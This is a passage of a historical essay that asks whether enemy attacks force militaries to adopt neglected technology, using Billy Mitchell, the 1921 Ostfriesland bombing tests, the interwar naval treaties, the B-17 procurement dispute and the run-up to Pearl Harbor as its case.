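# Attacks that forced militaries to adopt neglected technology: interwar air power, Pearl Harbor and the comparison with AI

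## What is the claim, and what would count as a case of it?

Between the two world wars, the US Army and Navy each had an air arm, and American officers and politicians argued for twenty years over how much aircraft would matter in the next war. On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. Many people have since drawn the general rule that the people who run a military will neglect an unproven weapon until an enemy uses it on them.

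The usual story centres on Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, an Army airman whose bombers sank a former German battleship in a 1921 trial. A Military.com article of October 2025, *This Army Pilot Proved Airplanes Could Sink Battleships and Predicted Pearl Harbor*, is typical. In it, Mitchell proves his point in 1921 and three years later predicts a dawn air attack on Pearl Harbor. His superiors dismiss him, court-martial him and go on building battleships. Then, on the day of the attack, "Mitchell's predictions were proven right, but it was too late", and the Navy learns his lesson through the deaths of 2,403 Americans. The history blog Station HYPO tells much the same story, and the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Milwaukee's Maverick Aviator* describes Mitchell as "first ignored, later persecuted and ultimately vindicated". Official institutions also repeat parts of the story.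 The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Brig. Gen. William "Billy" Mitchell*, for example, includes the "famous prediction".

### The claim in four steps

As a claim about militaries in general, the story comes to this:

1. A usable technology exists, and it has advocates.
2. Those in charge refuse it.
3. An enemy attack exposes the refusal as a mistake.
4. The military then adopts the technology, and does so because of the attack.

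All of these conditions have to hold at once. If the technology was not yet usable, refusing it may have been sensible. If nobody refused it, there was no refusal for the attack to expose. The military must also have adopted the technology because of the attack. Having more of it afterward is not enough to show this, since a country at war will usually have more of every weapon a year after an attack than it had before, whatever anyone thought of that weapon in peacetime.

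A military counts here as having adopted a technology when it has bought it in quantity, trained people to use it and written it into its plans. A prototype or a trial does not count. Scholars more often write about military innovation, which is a larger change. CNA, an American defence research organisation, defines innovation as "a significant change in an organization and its operational practice" that may make a force more effective. That definition does not mention equipment, so a navy could buy hundreds of aircraft and still not innovate if it kept the same doctrine, the official account of how it intends to fight, which governs training, organisation and purchases.

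### Who was in a position to refuse

In the interwar United States, "those in charge" were split between two departments. Congress set up the War Department in 1789 and the Navy Department in 1798, and did not bring them under one establishment until 1947, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Until then, each had its own civilian secretary and budget. The separation already had critics between the wars, and McClellan (1923), in *Will History Repeat Itself?*, discussed bills to merge the two into a single Department of Defense. The Army's airmen formed the Air Service, renamed the Air Corps in 1926, which was a branch of the Army like the infantry and the artillery. That year the Army declared that the mission of air units was "to aid the ground forces to gain decisive success", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rise of the Air Corps*. Naval aviation had its own bureau in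 the Navy Department from 1921.

The Joint Army and Navy Board brought the chiefs of both services together. It dated from 1903, and the two service secretaries revived it after the First World War. But according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Origin of Joint Concepts*, it had no authority to enforce its decisions. So no official below the President could grant an airman's request for a single national air policy.

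The most important Navy body for this history is the General Board, the panel of senior admirals that advised the Secretary of the Navy on policy and ship design. Its founding order, in the Navy Department Library's *Establishment of the General Board* (1900), gave seats to the Navy's senior admiral and the heads of intelligence and of the Naval War College. According to Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, the Board proposed each year how many ships of each type the Navy should build, and it held hearings to settle what a new design should be able to do. It had no executive power. The bureaus that designed hulls, guns and engines answered to the Secretary alone, and Congress funded them directly. The Board also allowed no minority reports, because it wanted its recommendations to look unanimous, and Price points out that its decisions did not always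 match opinion in the service. A General Board paper therefore may not represent the view of "the Navy" as a whole.

Congress controlled the money and provided forces in two steps. An authorization permits a purchase, and an appropriation supplies the cash. The House Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations Committee Authority, Process, and Impact* describes this arrangement alongside the constitutional rule that no money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Congress could authorize forces long before it funded them. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 approved building the fleet up to the limits the naval treaties allowed, with aircraft "in numbers commensurate with a treaty navy". But Roosevelt (1934), in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill*, told the public that it was "not a law for the construction of a single additional United States warship".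 Later Congresses would decide whether to fund the ships. In a more extreme case, Congress authorized 162 vessels in 1916, and the Navy was still building from that list in 1931.

From 1921, a department also had to get approval from the new Bureau of the Budget before asking Congress for money. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Race* (1938), the Navy had normally waited about four months between making its recommendations and having full authority to proceed. After the change, it began work on its fiscal 1929 budget in the spring of 1927. Interwar Congresses authorized ships and aircraft in occasional acts, not in a yearly defence authorization bill like today's. *Defense Lawmaking* (Chuzi 2020) traces the unbroken series of yearly bills back only fifty-nine years.

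### What the naval treaties allowed

A further limit on the Navy came from outside the country. In Washington on 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that capped their fleets of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these limits:

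| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| US total (same for Britain) | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| Japanese total | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons |
| Largest single ship | 35,000 tons | 27,000 tons, with two allowed at up to 33,000 |
| New ships | None laid down for ten years, with narrow exceptions | Allowed at once, within the total |

In 1930 the same powers agreed in London not to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 through 1936 either (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, Article 1, NavWeaps).

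The United States' battleship allowance was full from the start, because the capital ships it was to keep came to 525,850 tons once it had finished two ships under construction and scrapped two old ones. Its carrier allowance was almost empty, and the treaty classed any carrier already afloat or being built as "experimental", so the owner could replace it at any age. Each country could also convert two capital ships otherwise due for scrapping into large carriers. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, argue that these clauses did a lot to encourage carrier building. The US Navy used the conversion clause for the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, both of which entered service in 1927.

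The treaty also allowed governments to rebuild their old battleships only to protect them against aircraft and submarines, and they could add at most 3,000 tons to each ship. The United States, Britain and Japan promised to build no new fortifications or naval bases across much of the Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

The number of American warships in these years therefore depended partly on treaties signed by five governments and partly on Congress, which did not always approve the ships the treaties allowed. *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh, 1944), a history by the chairman of the Senate Naval Affairs Committee, describes a 1932 bill that would have authorized four new carriers when, by Walsh's count, the fleet had only two. The Senate passed the bill by 44 votes to 21, but the House took no action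 and it died.

### Five kinds of neglect

People who tell the Mitchell story tend to treat five different failings as one. The failings have different culprits and different remedies, and a country can have one while doing quite well on the rest.

The plainest case is refusing the weapon itself. According to the Military.com article, Admiral William Benson, the Chief of Naval Operations, said he could not conceive of any use the fleet would ever have for aircraft. That counts as a refusal if he said it and meant it.

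Refusing to fund a technology is different from rejecting it. The Air Corps Act of 1926 set a goal of 1,800 serviceable aircraft within five years. At the time, the Army had 229 modern aircraft, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Corps Development, 1919-1935*. Ten years after the act it had 946, according to the Army's official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Congress had approved the aircraft in law, but the money came late and the Depression reduced it. The rest of the Army was also short of funds, so it is hard to attribute the low count to contempt for the aeroplane in particular.

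Many airmen cared at least as much about organisation as about aircraft, and above all they wanted an air force independent of the Army. The U.S. Air Force's *1926 -- The U.S. Army Air Corps Act* says the 1926 act left the air arm's position in the War Department "essentially the same as before". A government can buy thousands of aircraft and still keep them under a general who thinks mainly in terms of ground war. The United States fought the whole of the Second World War without a separate air force and created one by statute in 1947.

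A military can neglect its defences against a weapon without doubting the weapon itself. A navy with excellent carriers of its own may leave its harbours short of fighters, guns and lookouts. The reverse also happens. The governments that set aside 3,000 tons a ship for protection in 1922 took bombs seriously but still meant to keep their battleships.

Last, commanders may fail to heed a warning. This is a failure of judgement about an enemy and may have little to do with the technology. For example, American Heritage's *Billy Mitchell's Prophecy* (2025) notes that Mitchell's forecast for Hawaii did not anticipate the development of the aircraft carrier. A commander could therefore have believed the whole forecast without ordering a carrier.

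When an enemy catches a fleet at anchor, the losses are strong evidence of poor defence or an unheeded warning, but much weaker evidence that anyone had refused to buy aircraft.

### Five questions to put to each case

1. Did the technology work when those in charge refused it? The fair comparison is with the machine on offer at the time. In 1907 the US Army's Quartermaster Department tested twelve automobiles and reported that they could not replace its standard transport, which meant feet and hooves. The episode comes from *Patterns of military innovation in the interwar period* (2012), a chapter first in print in 1996. Armies did later go over to motor vehicles, but that does not make the testers of 1907 wrong about those twelve cars.

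2. Who refused what? In February 1939 the House of Representatives struck $5 million for Guam out of a bill, by 205 votes to 168, and it would be easy to retell this as Congress refusing to fortify the island. The money was for a breakwater, dredging and seaplane ramps. Walsh insists that Congress never voted on fortifying Guam, because nobody had put the question to it. Sometimes the refusal comes from inside the service. When Roosevelt planned to ask for $500 million in late 1938, mostly with aircraft in mind, it was the War Department that talked him into giving the Air Corps only $300 million of it, so that the ground forces could have a share.

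3. Was adoption already under way? The thing to check is lead time, the time from ordering a weapon to having it ready for use. The carriers *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, which shipyards began in 1934, entered service in 1937 and 1938, and that leaves out the time Congress took before work began. Yards build faster in wartime. Even so, the large ships that fight in the first months after an attack are ships that somebody ordered well before it, so the date of the order says more than the date of delivery.

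4. What did the attack change? It might change budgets, doctrine, organisation, the names of the commanders, or only the public mood. It may also start a war, and war brings money for nearly everything, so a rise in the number of aircraft proves little unless aircraft also gained on other weapons. There is a believable route from attack to adoption, all the same. During the debate on naval expansion in 1938, opponents in the Senate demanded "some concrete evidence about being exposed to attack or invasion" before the country spent the money. An attack is exactly that evidence. (The expansion passed anyway, with 28 senators and 100 members of the House against it.)

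5. Would the change have come anyway, and when? This is the hardest to answer, since nobody can rerun the 1940s without Pearl Harbor. Programmes with money already behind them are some guide, and so are countries that changed without an attack. Looking only at militaries that suffered an attack and then adopted something would be selection on the outcome, which makes any pattern look more common than it is. The timing matters as well: if an attack brought a change forward by a year, it hastened the change, and "forced" is too strong a word.

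Scholars of military innovation disagree about where change comes from, which bears directly on this last question. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* describes the two best-known positions. Barry Posen holds that change comes largely from civilian leaders. Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War*, looks for it within the services, and one reviewer took from his book that innovation "seems easier in peacetime than war". If Posen is right, an attack could plausibly do what the four steps require by alarming civilian leaders enough to overrule their officers. On Rosen's account, an attack should matter much less, and the evidence to look for is what officers were already doing in peacetime.

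## Why were Billy Mitchell's demands for air power refused?

Billy Mitchell came home from France in early 1919 as the best-known airman in the US Army. The previous September he had led nearly 1,500 American and allied aircraft in the Saint-Mihiel offensive. On the way back he stopped in London and talked at length with Hugh Trenchard, who was about to take command of the Royal Air Force. Britain had created the RAF in 1918 by merging the air arms of its army and navy. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account of his 1919 campaign, Mitchell left London committed to the same kind of merger in the United States.

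Above all, Mitchell wanted an independent air force, equal in standing to the Army and the Navy, that would take over both services' aircraft. He also wanted it to defend the coast. The Army's responsibility had always ended at the water's edge, and the Navy dealt with threats further out. Mitchell argued that bombers could stop an invader far from shore, faster and more cheaply than ships could. Air Force Magazine's *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (2008), which is sympathetic to him, points out that coastal defence also came with a large share of a shrinking defence budget.

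Finally, he wanted the country to spend less on battleships and more on bombers. The popular form of this argument was that a $30,000 aeroplane could sink a $40 million battleship. In 1921, when he was worried about losing bombers at sea, Mitchell himself said they cost $60,000 or $70,000 each, "at least".

The Army and Navy already had aircraft and meant to keep them. The quarrel was mostly about who would command the aircraft and how much of the budget aviation should get.

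### The first refusals, 1919–1920

Mitchell's first meeting with the admirals was friendly. The General Board had heard that he wanted a single air service and invited him to testify in April 1919. Both sides agreed that someone should test how well ships withstood air attack. Mitchell also lectured the Board on why floatplanes made poor fighters, which put him on the side of the naval officers who were trying to get the Navy its first carrier. Later that month he asked for two carriers with 900-foot flight decks for the Army's own Air Service.

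The Army was harder to persuade. In the same month General John J. Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, appointed a board under Major General Joseph Dickman to work out the lessons of the war. The board concluded that aircraft working independently of ground troops could not "materially affect the conduct of the war as a whole" (quoted in Tate 1998, *The Army and Its Air Corps*). It wanted aviation to remain an auxiliary of the infantry, like the cavalry and the artillery. It accepted that better technology might change this, but thought a large air force would be worth its great cost only after aviation had proved itself.

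Newton Baker, the Secretary of War, sent his assistant secretary, Benedict Crowell, to study aviation in Europe that spring, with orders to collect facts and stay out of policy. Crowell's mission nevertheless recommended a single department of aeronautics, and Baker said the mission had "gone too far". Representative Charles Curry and Senator Harry New introduced bills similar to Crowell's proposal, and Baker convened another board to examine them. Its chairman was Major General Charles Menoher, the head of the Air Service and a former artillery officer, and the other four members were also artillerymen. Menoher telegraphed about fifty senior commanders who had had air units under them in the war, and all of them wanted the Army to keep control. A historian quoted in the Naval Institute's account concluded that "the cards were stacked against an honest appraisal".

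Curry's bill never left its committee. New told the Senate in January 1920 that his bill would save $63 million, but the Senate sent it back to committee, where it died. Instead, the airmen got a 1920 law that made the Air Service a combatant arm of the Army.

The process was not very fair to Mitchell, but the evidence for his claims was also thin. Tate reports that American airmen dropped only 138 tons of bombs in the First World War and never went more than 160 miles into enemy territory. Plans for strategic bombing (attacks on an enemy's industry, cities or transport rather than its forces in the field) had produced nothing by the Armistice. Baker thought the aeroplane "a miracle", but also expensive, fragile and vulnerable to anti-aircraft guns, which were improving quickly. He ruled out bombing inland cities on ethical grounds. Funding was also shrinking, and the Air Service fell from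 195,023 officers and men on the day of the Armistice to 15,875 by the middle of 1919.

Baker's caution seems to me a reasonable judgement about aircraft, given what anyone knew in 1919. But the Dickman Board's version of it required aviation to prove itself before it got the money, when it would have needed much of that money to do so.

Popular accounts tend to cast Admiral William Benson, the Chief of Naval Operations, as the worst of those who refused Mitchell's demands. Air Force Magazine attributes to him the remark that the fleet would never have a use for aircraft, and quotes him as saying that "Aviation is just a lot of noise". It gives no source for either remark, so neither is reliable evidence of what he thought.

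Benson's actions are better documented. In August 1919, near the end of his time in office, he abolished the Navy's aviation office and divided its work among other parts of his staff. He did not tell Franklin Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy. Roosevelt denied to Congress that it had happened, and had to retract the denial when Mitchell produced a copy of the order. Benson had demoted aviation within the Navy Department, but Mitchell told senators that naval aviation did "not exist as an air arm" and left out that its work was continuing under other officers.

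### The bombing of the Ostfriesland

Mitchell told the House Appropriations Committee in January 1921 that his airmen could sink any ship in existence, and asked for a battleship to prove it on. The Navy had already run a trial in late 1920 on the old battleship *Indiana* and had tried to keep it secret. When photographs of the damage reached the newspapers, the Navy released a report by Captain William Leahy, who thought it improbable that bombs could destroy a modern battleship. Few people were likely to believe the Navy after it came out that the aircraft had dropped only dummy bombs and that the Navy had set off explosive charges separately.

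Air Force Magazine says that the Navy agreed to joint tests only when two resolutions in Congress were about to compel it to. Johnson, the naval officer who had directed the air operations, says in his 1959 account, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*, that the Navy had planned the tests by December 1920 and invited the Army in February 1921. Both accounts may be true. The targets were German warships that the United States had acquired after the war and had to destroy or disarm by August 1921. The largest was the *Ostfriesland*, a battleship that the Germans had repaired after a mine badly damaged it following the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

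The Navy wanted the tests to show what each size of bomb did to each type of ship. It planned to start with small bombs and work up to larger ones, and to have a board of officers go aboard the larger ships after each attack to inspect the damage. Mitchell wanted to attack at full strength. Captain Watts, speaking for the Navy at a planning conference in May 1921, objected that a 2,000-pound bomb would sink a destroyer immediately and the experiment would be "robbed of its value".

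Mitchell and the Navy also disagreed about the site. Mitchell suggested a spot about 30 miles off Cape Hatteras, which would be safer for his land-based aircraft, while the Navy chose one 60 or 70 miles out. According to the minutes in the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921), the Navy objected to Hatteras because using it would mean setting up another air base. The Navy had specified a depth of 50 fathoms, and Mitchell gave the depth of his own site as 100 fathoms (600 feet). The minutes do not support Air Force Magazine's claim that the Navy insisted on at least 100 fathoms and rejected suitable places closer to shore to make things as hard as possible for Mitchell.

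Mitchell also asked for torpedoes and did not get them, but the Navy agreed to the Army's request for at least two hits with its heaviest bomb. At the end of the second conference Mitchell said, "Everything is satisfactory to us", though he complained that his crews had never dropped a bomb on any vessel.

The attacks on the *Ostfriesland* took place on 20 and 21 July 1921. Johnson (1921), in *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, gave these figures three months later:

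| Day | Service | Weight of each bomb | Dropped | Direct hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Navy | 250 lb | 33 | 8 |
| 20 July | Navy | 550 lb | 8 | 4 |
| 20 July | Army | 600 lb | 11 | 1 |
| 21 July | Army | 1,000 lb | 5 | 3 |
| 21 July | Army | 2,000 lb | 7 | 0 |

(Air Force Magazine counts only one hit with the 1,000-pound bombs.)

The bombs that hit the ship on the first day did little damage. Those that fell in the water beside it did much more, because water transmits the force of an explosion to the hull better than air does. By evening several compartments were leaking. By morning the stern was three feet lower in the water, the ship leaned five degrees to port, and water had entered the engine and boiler rooms.

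On the second day the Navy halted the 1,000-pound attack for an inspection while the Army's bombers still had nine bombs left. As the last flight waited to take off, Johnson ordered it to bring no more than three 2,000-pound bombs. Mitchell sent every aircraft he had ready, and signalled that they would continue until they had made the two direct hits the agreement allowed. His crews had orders to aim for the water beside the ship, because this was the best way to sink it and meant they would never use up their two hits. The ship sank 22 minutes after the first of six 2,000-pound bombs fell, and another crew dropped a seventh where it had gone down.

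Mitchell arguably exploited a loose rule, although the Navy complained for years that he had broken the rules. He told Congress that the Navy had tried to stop him sinking the ship, and Johnson's late order is the best evidence for this, since three bombs were unlikely to produce two direct hits. Mitchell showed that aircraft could sink a battleship, which was what Congress wanted to know, but the Navy did not get all of its data. No 2,000-pound bomb hit the *Ostfriesland*, so nobody learned what one would do on or below the deck, and the Navy never carried out its planned firing trials with 14-inch armour-piercing shells.

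### What the sinking proved

The official observers listed the conditions that had made the tests easy for the airmen. The German ships lay at anchor, with no crews to stop the flooding and no guns or fighters to defend them. A line of destroyers marked the route to the target. The weather was good, and the aircraft bombed from low altitude. The observers still concluded that the aeroplane was "a powerful weapon of offense", because aircraft had sunk every ship they attacked with live bombs.

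The *Ostfriesland* was also in poor condition for a test of flooding. Inspectors who went aboard after the attack with 600-pound bombs found that looters had badly damaged the ship, according to *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3* on the naval history blog Naval Gazing.

Some of the artificial conditions worked in the ship's favour, such as the absence of a crew. Johnson acknowledged in 1921 that the tests did not show how bombs would affect men, machinery or communications, and he thought the ships would probably have been out of action some time before they sank. However, no direct hit had gone through an armoured deck.

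The Navy arranged one test against a moving ship. On 29 June its seaplanes searched for the old battleship *Iowa*, which was under radio control somewhere off the coast between Cape Hatteras and Cape Henlopen, and attacked it with dummy bombs. They found the ship, but only 2 of their 80 bombs hit it. The *Iowa* was zigzagging slowly, and the aircraft bombed from 4,000 feet, about twice the height of the other tests. Johnson defended the pilots by calculating that the same bombs would have hit a ship the size of the *Ostfriesland* 15 times. However, the pilots were not under fire. This test came closest to war at sea, but Mitchell had declined to take part, arguing that an attack without live bombs was meaningless.

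Both sides drew the conclusions they had hoped for from the bombing tests. According to *Bombs and Battleships*, a newspaper report of September 1921, Menoher said the real lesson was that a bomb could sink a battleship, while naval men said the tests had only proved what everybody already knew. In August, the Joint Army and Navy Board had called the battleship "still the backbone of the fleet" in a report that Pershing signed. It said aircraft had added to the dangers battleships faced but had not made them obsolete. Mitchell wrote his own report contradicting this, which soon appeared in the newspapers. In 1923 he sank another old battleship, the *Virginia*. Pershing then issued a statement, which he had let the Navy edit, saying he hoped nobody would treat tests on obsolete ships as conclusive.

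Johnson's 1921 article gives the best technical case for waiting. He wrote that bombers flying from land could sink ships 100 or 200 miles out and would largely replace coastal fortifications, which conceded much of Mitchell's argument about the coast. But the United States had no carriers, and only the lightest aircraft could land on existing ones. Those aircraft could not carry torpedoes, or bombs heavy enough to seriously damage an armoured ship. Johnson expected ships more than 200 miles from shore to be fairly safe until heavy bombers could fly from carriers. He also warned that a navy that failed to develop aviation would be in serious danger against one that had.

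### The boards, the court-martial and the Air Corps Act

Mitchell's complaints continued, and in 1924 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Florian Lampert of Wisconsin to investigate the air services. The committee heard months of evidence, including testimony from Mitchell. Because of his attacks on the War and Navy Departments, the War Department did not reappoint him as assistant chief of the Air Service in 1925 and sent him to Texas as a colonel.

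In September 1925 the Navy's airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm over Ohio. Mitchell told the press that such accidents came from the "almost treasonable administration of the national defense" by the War and Navy Departments. The Army court-martialled him for conduct prejudicial to good order and discipline. That December the court found him guilty and suspended him from duty for five years, and he resigned early in 1926. The trial gave his views on air power a great deal of publicity, but the charge concerned his accusation against his superiors rather than those views.

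President Calvin Coolidge had meanwhile appointed his own board, under the banker Dwight Morrow, which reported shortly before the Lampert Committee. The Lampert Committee proposed a unified air force, independent of the Army and Navy, and a department of defence to coordinate all three. The Morrow Board thought aircraft had not yet shown enough value in independent operations to justify a separate department, at least for a country with an ocean on either side. It instead recommended more aircraft and a better position for aviation within the Army.

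Congress followed the Morrow Board's advice and refused the airmen independence. The Air Corps Act of 1926 instead gave them a new name, an assistant secretary of war for aviation, representation on the General Staff and the five-year programme for 1,800 aircraft.

Opinion within the government was less settled than this outcome suggests. Major General Mason Patrick, the engineer Pershing had brought in to run the Air Service after Menoher, argued in 1925 that the head of a combined air force should have as much say in the conduct of a war as the top general and admiral. Secretary of War John Weeks admitted that he was more uncertain about aircraft than about any other subject in his department. *The Paradoxical Paradigm* (Ivy, 1997) quotes both men.

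Mitchell's wish to take over coastal defence was partly granted after he left. In 1931 General Douglas MacArthur, the Army's Chief of Staff, and Admiral William Pratt, the Chief of Naval Operations, agreed that the Army's aircraft would defend the coast and the Navy's would stay with the fleet. The Navy abandoned the agreement after Pratt retired. Mitchell had also wanted to take money from battleships, but the naval treaties left almost no battleship building to cancel until the end of 1936.

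In 1934 the Army's pilots took over air mail delivery and had a series of fatal crashes. The War Department responded by appointing another board, chaired by Newton Baker, who was now out of office. The board again rejected an independent air force but supported a General Headquarters Air Force, which would put the Army's combat aircraft under one airman instead of dividing them among the commanders of ground troops. The Army set this up in 1935. McClendon (1996), in *Autonomy of the Air Arm*, calls it a "compromise", and it gave the airmen something close to the tactical command Mitchell had proposed in 1919.

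The Baker Board recommended 2,320 aircraft, and Congress authorized that number in 1936. The Air Corps then had little more than half of the 1,800 that the 1926 act had set as its goal. Yet the Army had made cuts in its other arms so that the Air Corps could grow, as a chart in Tate shows.

### The B-17

Of these cases, the dispute over long-range bombers comes closest to the refusal of a working weapon. In July 1935 Boeing first flew the four-engined aircraft that became the B-17, which could carry bombs much further than the Army's existing bombers. The prototype crashed that October because the crew had taken off with its controls locked. The Army ordered 13 of the new bombers for trials, but it chose the twin-engined Douglas B-18 for its main purchase of 133 aircraft. The B-18 had a shorter range, and each one cost about 60 per cent as much.

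The General Staff defended this choice for the next three years. It argued that national policy was defensive and that the Navy was responsible for the sea beyond the coastal zone. Nobody had shown that one B-17 was worth the two or three smaller bombers that the same money would buy. In the summer of 1938 the War Department told the Air Corps to leave heavy bombers out of its plans for fiscal 1940. The expansion laws of 1938–1940 soon superseded that decision, but the Air Corps had fewer than twenty B-17s when war began in Europe in September 1939.

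By then, immature technology was mostly no longer an excuse. The B-17 flew well, and the airmen who would use it wanted it. The staff officers still had an argument about money, and their last point was a fair question about a bomber that nobody had yet used in a war. Some of their other points were really about which service should do what. Congress also measured the programme in numbers of aircraft, and buying cheaper bombers raised the count faster.

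### How well did bombers do against ships?

Airmen had promoted the long-range bomber partly for coastal defence, so the war tested the claim Mitchell had been making since 1919. His bombers had flown level over the target, as the B-17 did, and level bombing proved very inaccurate against ships at sea.

Commander Patton, a Naval War College officer, collected the figures in *AAA Umbrella vs Rain of Bombs*, an article on the history website Navy General Board. Before the war, the US Navy expected level bombers to hit a large warship at sea with about 8 per cent of their bombs. In practice, almost none hit when the ship could manoeuvre. When B-17s attacked the Japanese battleship *Hiei*, which was crippled and could not steer, 2 per cent of their bombs hit. Patton finds only one warship that level bombers sank at sea, a Japanese destroyer whose captain thought so little of the attacking B-17s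 that he did not turn away. This can be true only of unguided bombs, because German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with radio-guided ones in 1943.

Level bombing worked better against ships that could not move. Japanese level bombers at Pearl Harbor hit the moored American battleships with 16 per cent of their bombs, one of which sank the *Arizona*. British heavy bombers sank the German battleship *Tirpitz* at anchor in Norway, but it took attacks by 521 bombers over many months. The *Ostfriesland* test was therefore a decent guide to what bombers could do to a fleet in harbour, though the *Iowa* test, in which 2 of 80 bombs hit, was a better guide to what they could do on the open sea.

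Mitchell was also wrong that only aircraft could stop aircraft. By Patton's count, about 7,600 attacking aircraft got within range of American ships' guns during the war, and the guns shot down 2,256 of them. Fighters shot down 1,394 others before they got that close.

Battleships were still vulnerable to aircraft, which sank almost as many warships in the war as submarines and surface ships did together. But most of the successes against ships at sea came from torpedo aircraft and from dive bombers, which release their bombs low in a steep dive. Mitchell had asked to try torpedoes in 1921, and the Navy would have learned something useful if it had let him. He was right that aircraft would become the main danger to battleships, but largely wrong about which types would sink them and how.

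### The forecast of an attack on Hawaii

Mitchell's reputation as a prophet rests mainly on a 525-page report he wrote in 1924 after an inspection tour of the Pacific. In it he forecast a Japanese air attack on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, with bombs falling on the Ford Island airfield at 7:30 in the morning. The 1941 attack began about half an hour later in the day. According to Air Force Magazine, the Army's War Plans Division dismissed the forecast as "exaggerated" and "unsound".

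The rest of the plan is less familiar. In the extracts that American Heritage has published, Japan's aircraft arrive by sea and attack from land:

- Ten submarines carry sixty fighters in crates to Niihau, the westernmost of the main Hawaiian islands, where the crews assemble them overnight.
- Two transport ships take a hundred bombers to Midway, where the Japanese lay out an airfield on the sand.
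- The bombers fly eleven hours from Midway to Niihau, and attack Oahu from there, 150 miles away.

By Mitchell's own figures, an American bomber of the time with an extra tank could stay in the air for about six hours. He thought filling the bomb compartments with fuel would "easily" raise this to sixteen.

Mitchell's predicted attack does not involve carriers, although the two transports could have had a temporary deck for aircraft to take off from. The omission is odd, because he had asked for two carriers of his own five years earlier. Later accounts overlook this, and even Ivy, who is very critical of Mitchell, credits him with predicting a carrier-based strike.

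The targets differ as well. The National Archives' *A People at War* says the report described battleships as particularly vulnerable to air attack. But Mitchell's list of objectives on Oahu has airfields, barracks, fuel tanks, water supplies, the submarine station and the city of Honolulu, and no battleships.

Mitchell foresaw that Japan might open a war with an air attack on Hawaii, and roughly at what time of day. But an officer in 1924 could reasonably have thought the plan Mitchell described was unsound, because it depended on a secret landing, an improvised airfield more than a thousand miles from Oahu, and bombers with nearly three times the endurance of the Army's.

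### Did Mitchell damage his own cause?

Ivy, an Air Force officer, calls Mitchell the "inept leader" mainly responsible for the lack of an independent air force between the wars. He argues that leaders change a large organisation by understanding it and working within it, as Rear Admiral William Moffett did for naval aviation, but that Mitchell made enemies of the people whose consent he needed.

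Mitchell's campaign for an independent air force antagonised the Navy. He promoted the idea to fellow passengers on the ship home in February 1919, and Jerome Hunsaker, the Navy's leading aircraft designer, took an immediate dislike to him. Within weeks Hunsaker was warning the General Board about the plan to absorb naval aviation. That August Mitchell told senators that the Board agreed with him that air power could make surface navies almost useless. Benson demanded to know the basis for this, and Baker had to admit that the statement "was not justified". In October Mitchell claimed that naval aviators secretly favoured a single air service. Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, replied with a four-page letter listing eight errors in the testimony of Mitchell and two other Army officers. Most of the Navy's regular aviators opposed a single service. They wanted carriers, as Mitchell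 did in 1919, and might have been his allies if he had not been trying to take their aircraft away.

Tate sees a longer-lasting effect on Mitchell's followers, who learned from him to accept nothing short of an independent air force. Mitchell believed that his opponents were stupid or immoral, and never admitted that peacetime budgets had held aviation back as much as obstruction had.

Mitchell defended his use of the newspapers by arguing that military systems change only through "the pressure of public opinion or disaster in war". On this view, polite argument inside the War Department would have got nowhere. The treatment of Crowell's report and the Navy's secrecy about the *Indiana* give him some support. General Henry Arnold, a friend of Mitchell's who led the Army's air forces in the Second World War, conceded that Mitchell's constant use of the press had oversimplified the question,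 but thought the airmen had to keep their service in the public eye.

Air Force Magazine adds that the Navy's aviators benefited from what Mitchell had done, and that the Navy opened its Bureau of Aeronautics in August 1921, less than three weeks after the *Ostfriesland* sank. Congress had passed the law creating the bureau on 12 July, before anyone had bombed the ship, so the sinking cannot have been the cause. Fear of Mitchell's single air service may well have helped the law pass.

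I find Ivy's stronger claim hard to accept. The Dickman Board rejected an independent air force in the spring of 1919, when Mitchell had been home for only a few months and most of his insults were still to come. Baker, Pershing and nearly all the senior commanders opposed it for reasons that had little to do with him. Britain had formed its separate air force in the middle of a war, after German aircraft had bombed London, and no American city had been attacked that way. A more tactful man might have won the Air Corps Act a few years earlier, but he is less likely to have won independence.

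It is also doubtful that the country would have been better armed if Mitchell had got everything he asked for. Johnson blames the Royal Air Force's control of British naval aviation for the weakness of the Royal Navy's air arm in 1942. He was a naval officer defending his own service, but the Pacific war gives his argument some support, because the United States and Japan, which fought the great carrier battles there, had both let their navies control their own aircraft.

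## How far had the United States adopted air power before December 1941?

By December 1941 the US Navy had seven fleet carriers (large aircraft carriers fast enough to operate with the battle fleet) and had ordered eleven more. Its officers had practised with carriers for nearly twenty years. The Army's air arm grew later, and many of its units still existed mostly on paper when Japan attacked, but Congress had been funding it generously for almost three years.

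### Moffett and the Bureau of Aeronautics

When the Navy opened its Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, it put Rear Admiral William Moffett in charge. Moffett had commanded a battleship and was not a pilot. He ran the bureau for twelve years and argued mainly that aircraft would help the fleet win the kind of battle it already expected to fight. Aircraft could find the enemy, watch where the battleships' shells fell and stop enemy aircraft from doing the same. An admiral could accept all this without giving up his belief in battleships. Moffett courted newspapers and congressmen as eagerly as Mitchell did, but he used them to oppose Mitchell's proposal for a single air service, not to attack the Navy's own leaders.

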